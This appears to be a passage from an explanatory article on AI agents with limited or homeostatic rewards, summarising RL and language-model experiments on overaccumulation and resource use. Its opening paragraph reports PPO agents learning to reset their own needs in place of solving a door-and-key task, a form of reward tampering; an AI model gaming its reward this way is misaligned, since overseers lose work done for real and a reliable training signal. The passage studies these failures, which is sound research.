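Agents whose total reward is limited can also fail by tampering with the reward, which is a separate problem from accumulation. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), PPO agents with a homeostatic reward learned to solve a door-and-key task in only 2 of 80 training runs when they had an action that simply reset their needs, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. Solving the task would have earned more than resetting needs ever could, so the failure came from the learning method.

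### Tests of language models

Pihlakas and Kuriakose removed the map and gave language models a purely numerical task. At each step, the model chose how much to add to a quantity, which then changed by a random whole number from −5 to 3, an average loss of 1. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. It lost no points while the quantity was within 10 units of the target, but outside that range it lost 10 points per step for each unit of deviation. It could add any amount at any step, so it had no reason to build up a reserve.

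The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on this task and three others, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each model. The models saw every earlier action and its rewards. In many runs they behaved sensibly for tens of steps, and in some they succeeded to the end. In others they began raising a quantity far past its useful level, sometimes by larger and larger amounts. When they had two goals, they often neglected one.

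Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions instead of responding to the consequences. If so, the excess would be closer to that of the people who went on earning chocolates they could not eat, and would have nothing to do with an uncertain future. The researchers identified these patterns by reading the logs, so the results do not give a precise failure rate. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

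In another task, the model could draw on a store of a renewable resource, which grew back after each harvest up to a maximum of 20 units. Under the growth formula, a model could take 5 units from a full stock at every step without reducing it over time. GPT-4o-mini tended to let the stock fill up and then harvest too little, often repeating the same few amounts. Leaving more in the stock brought no benefit because it was already full.
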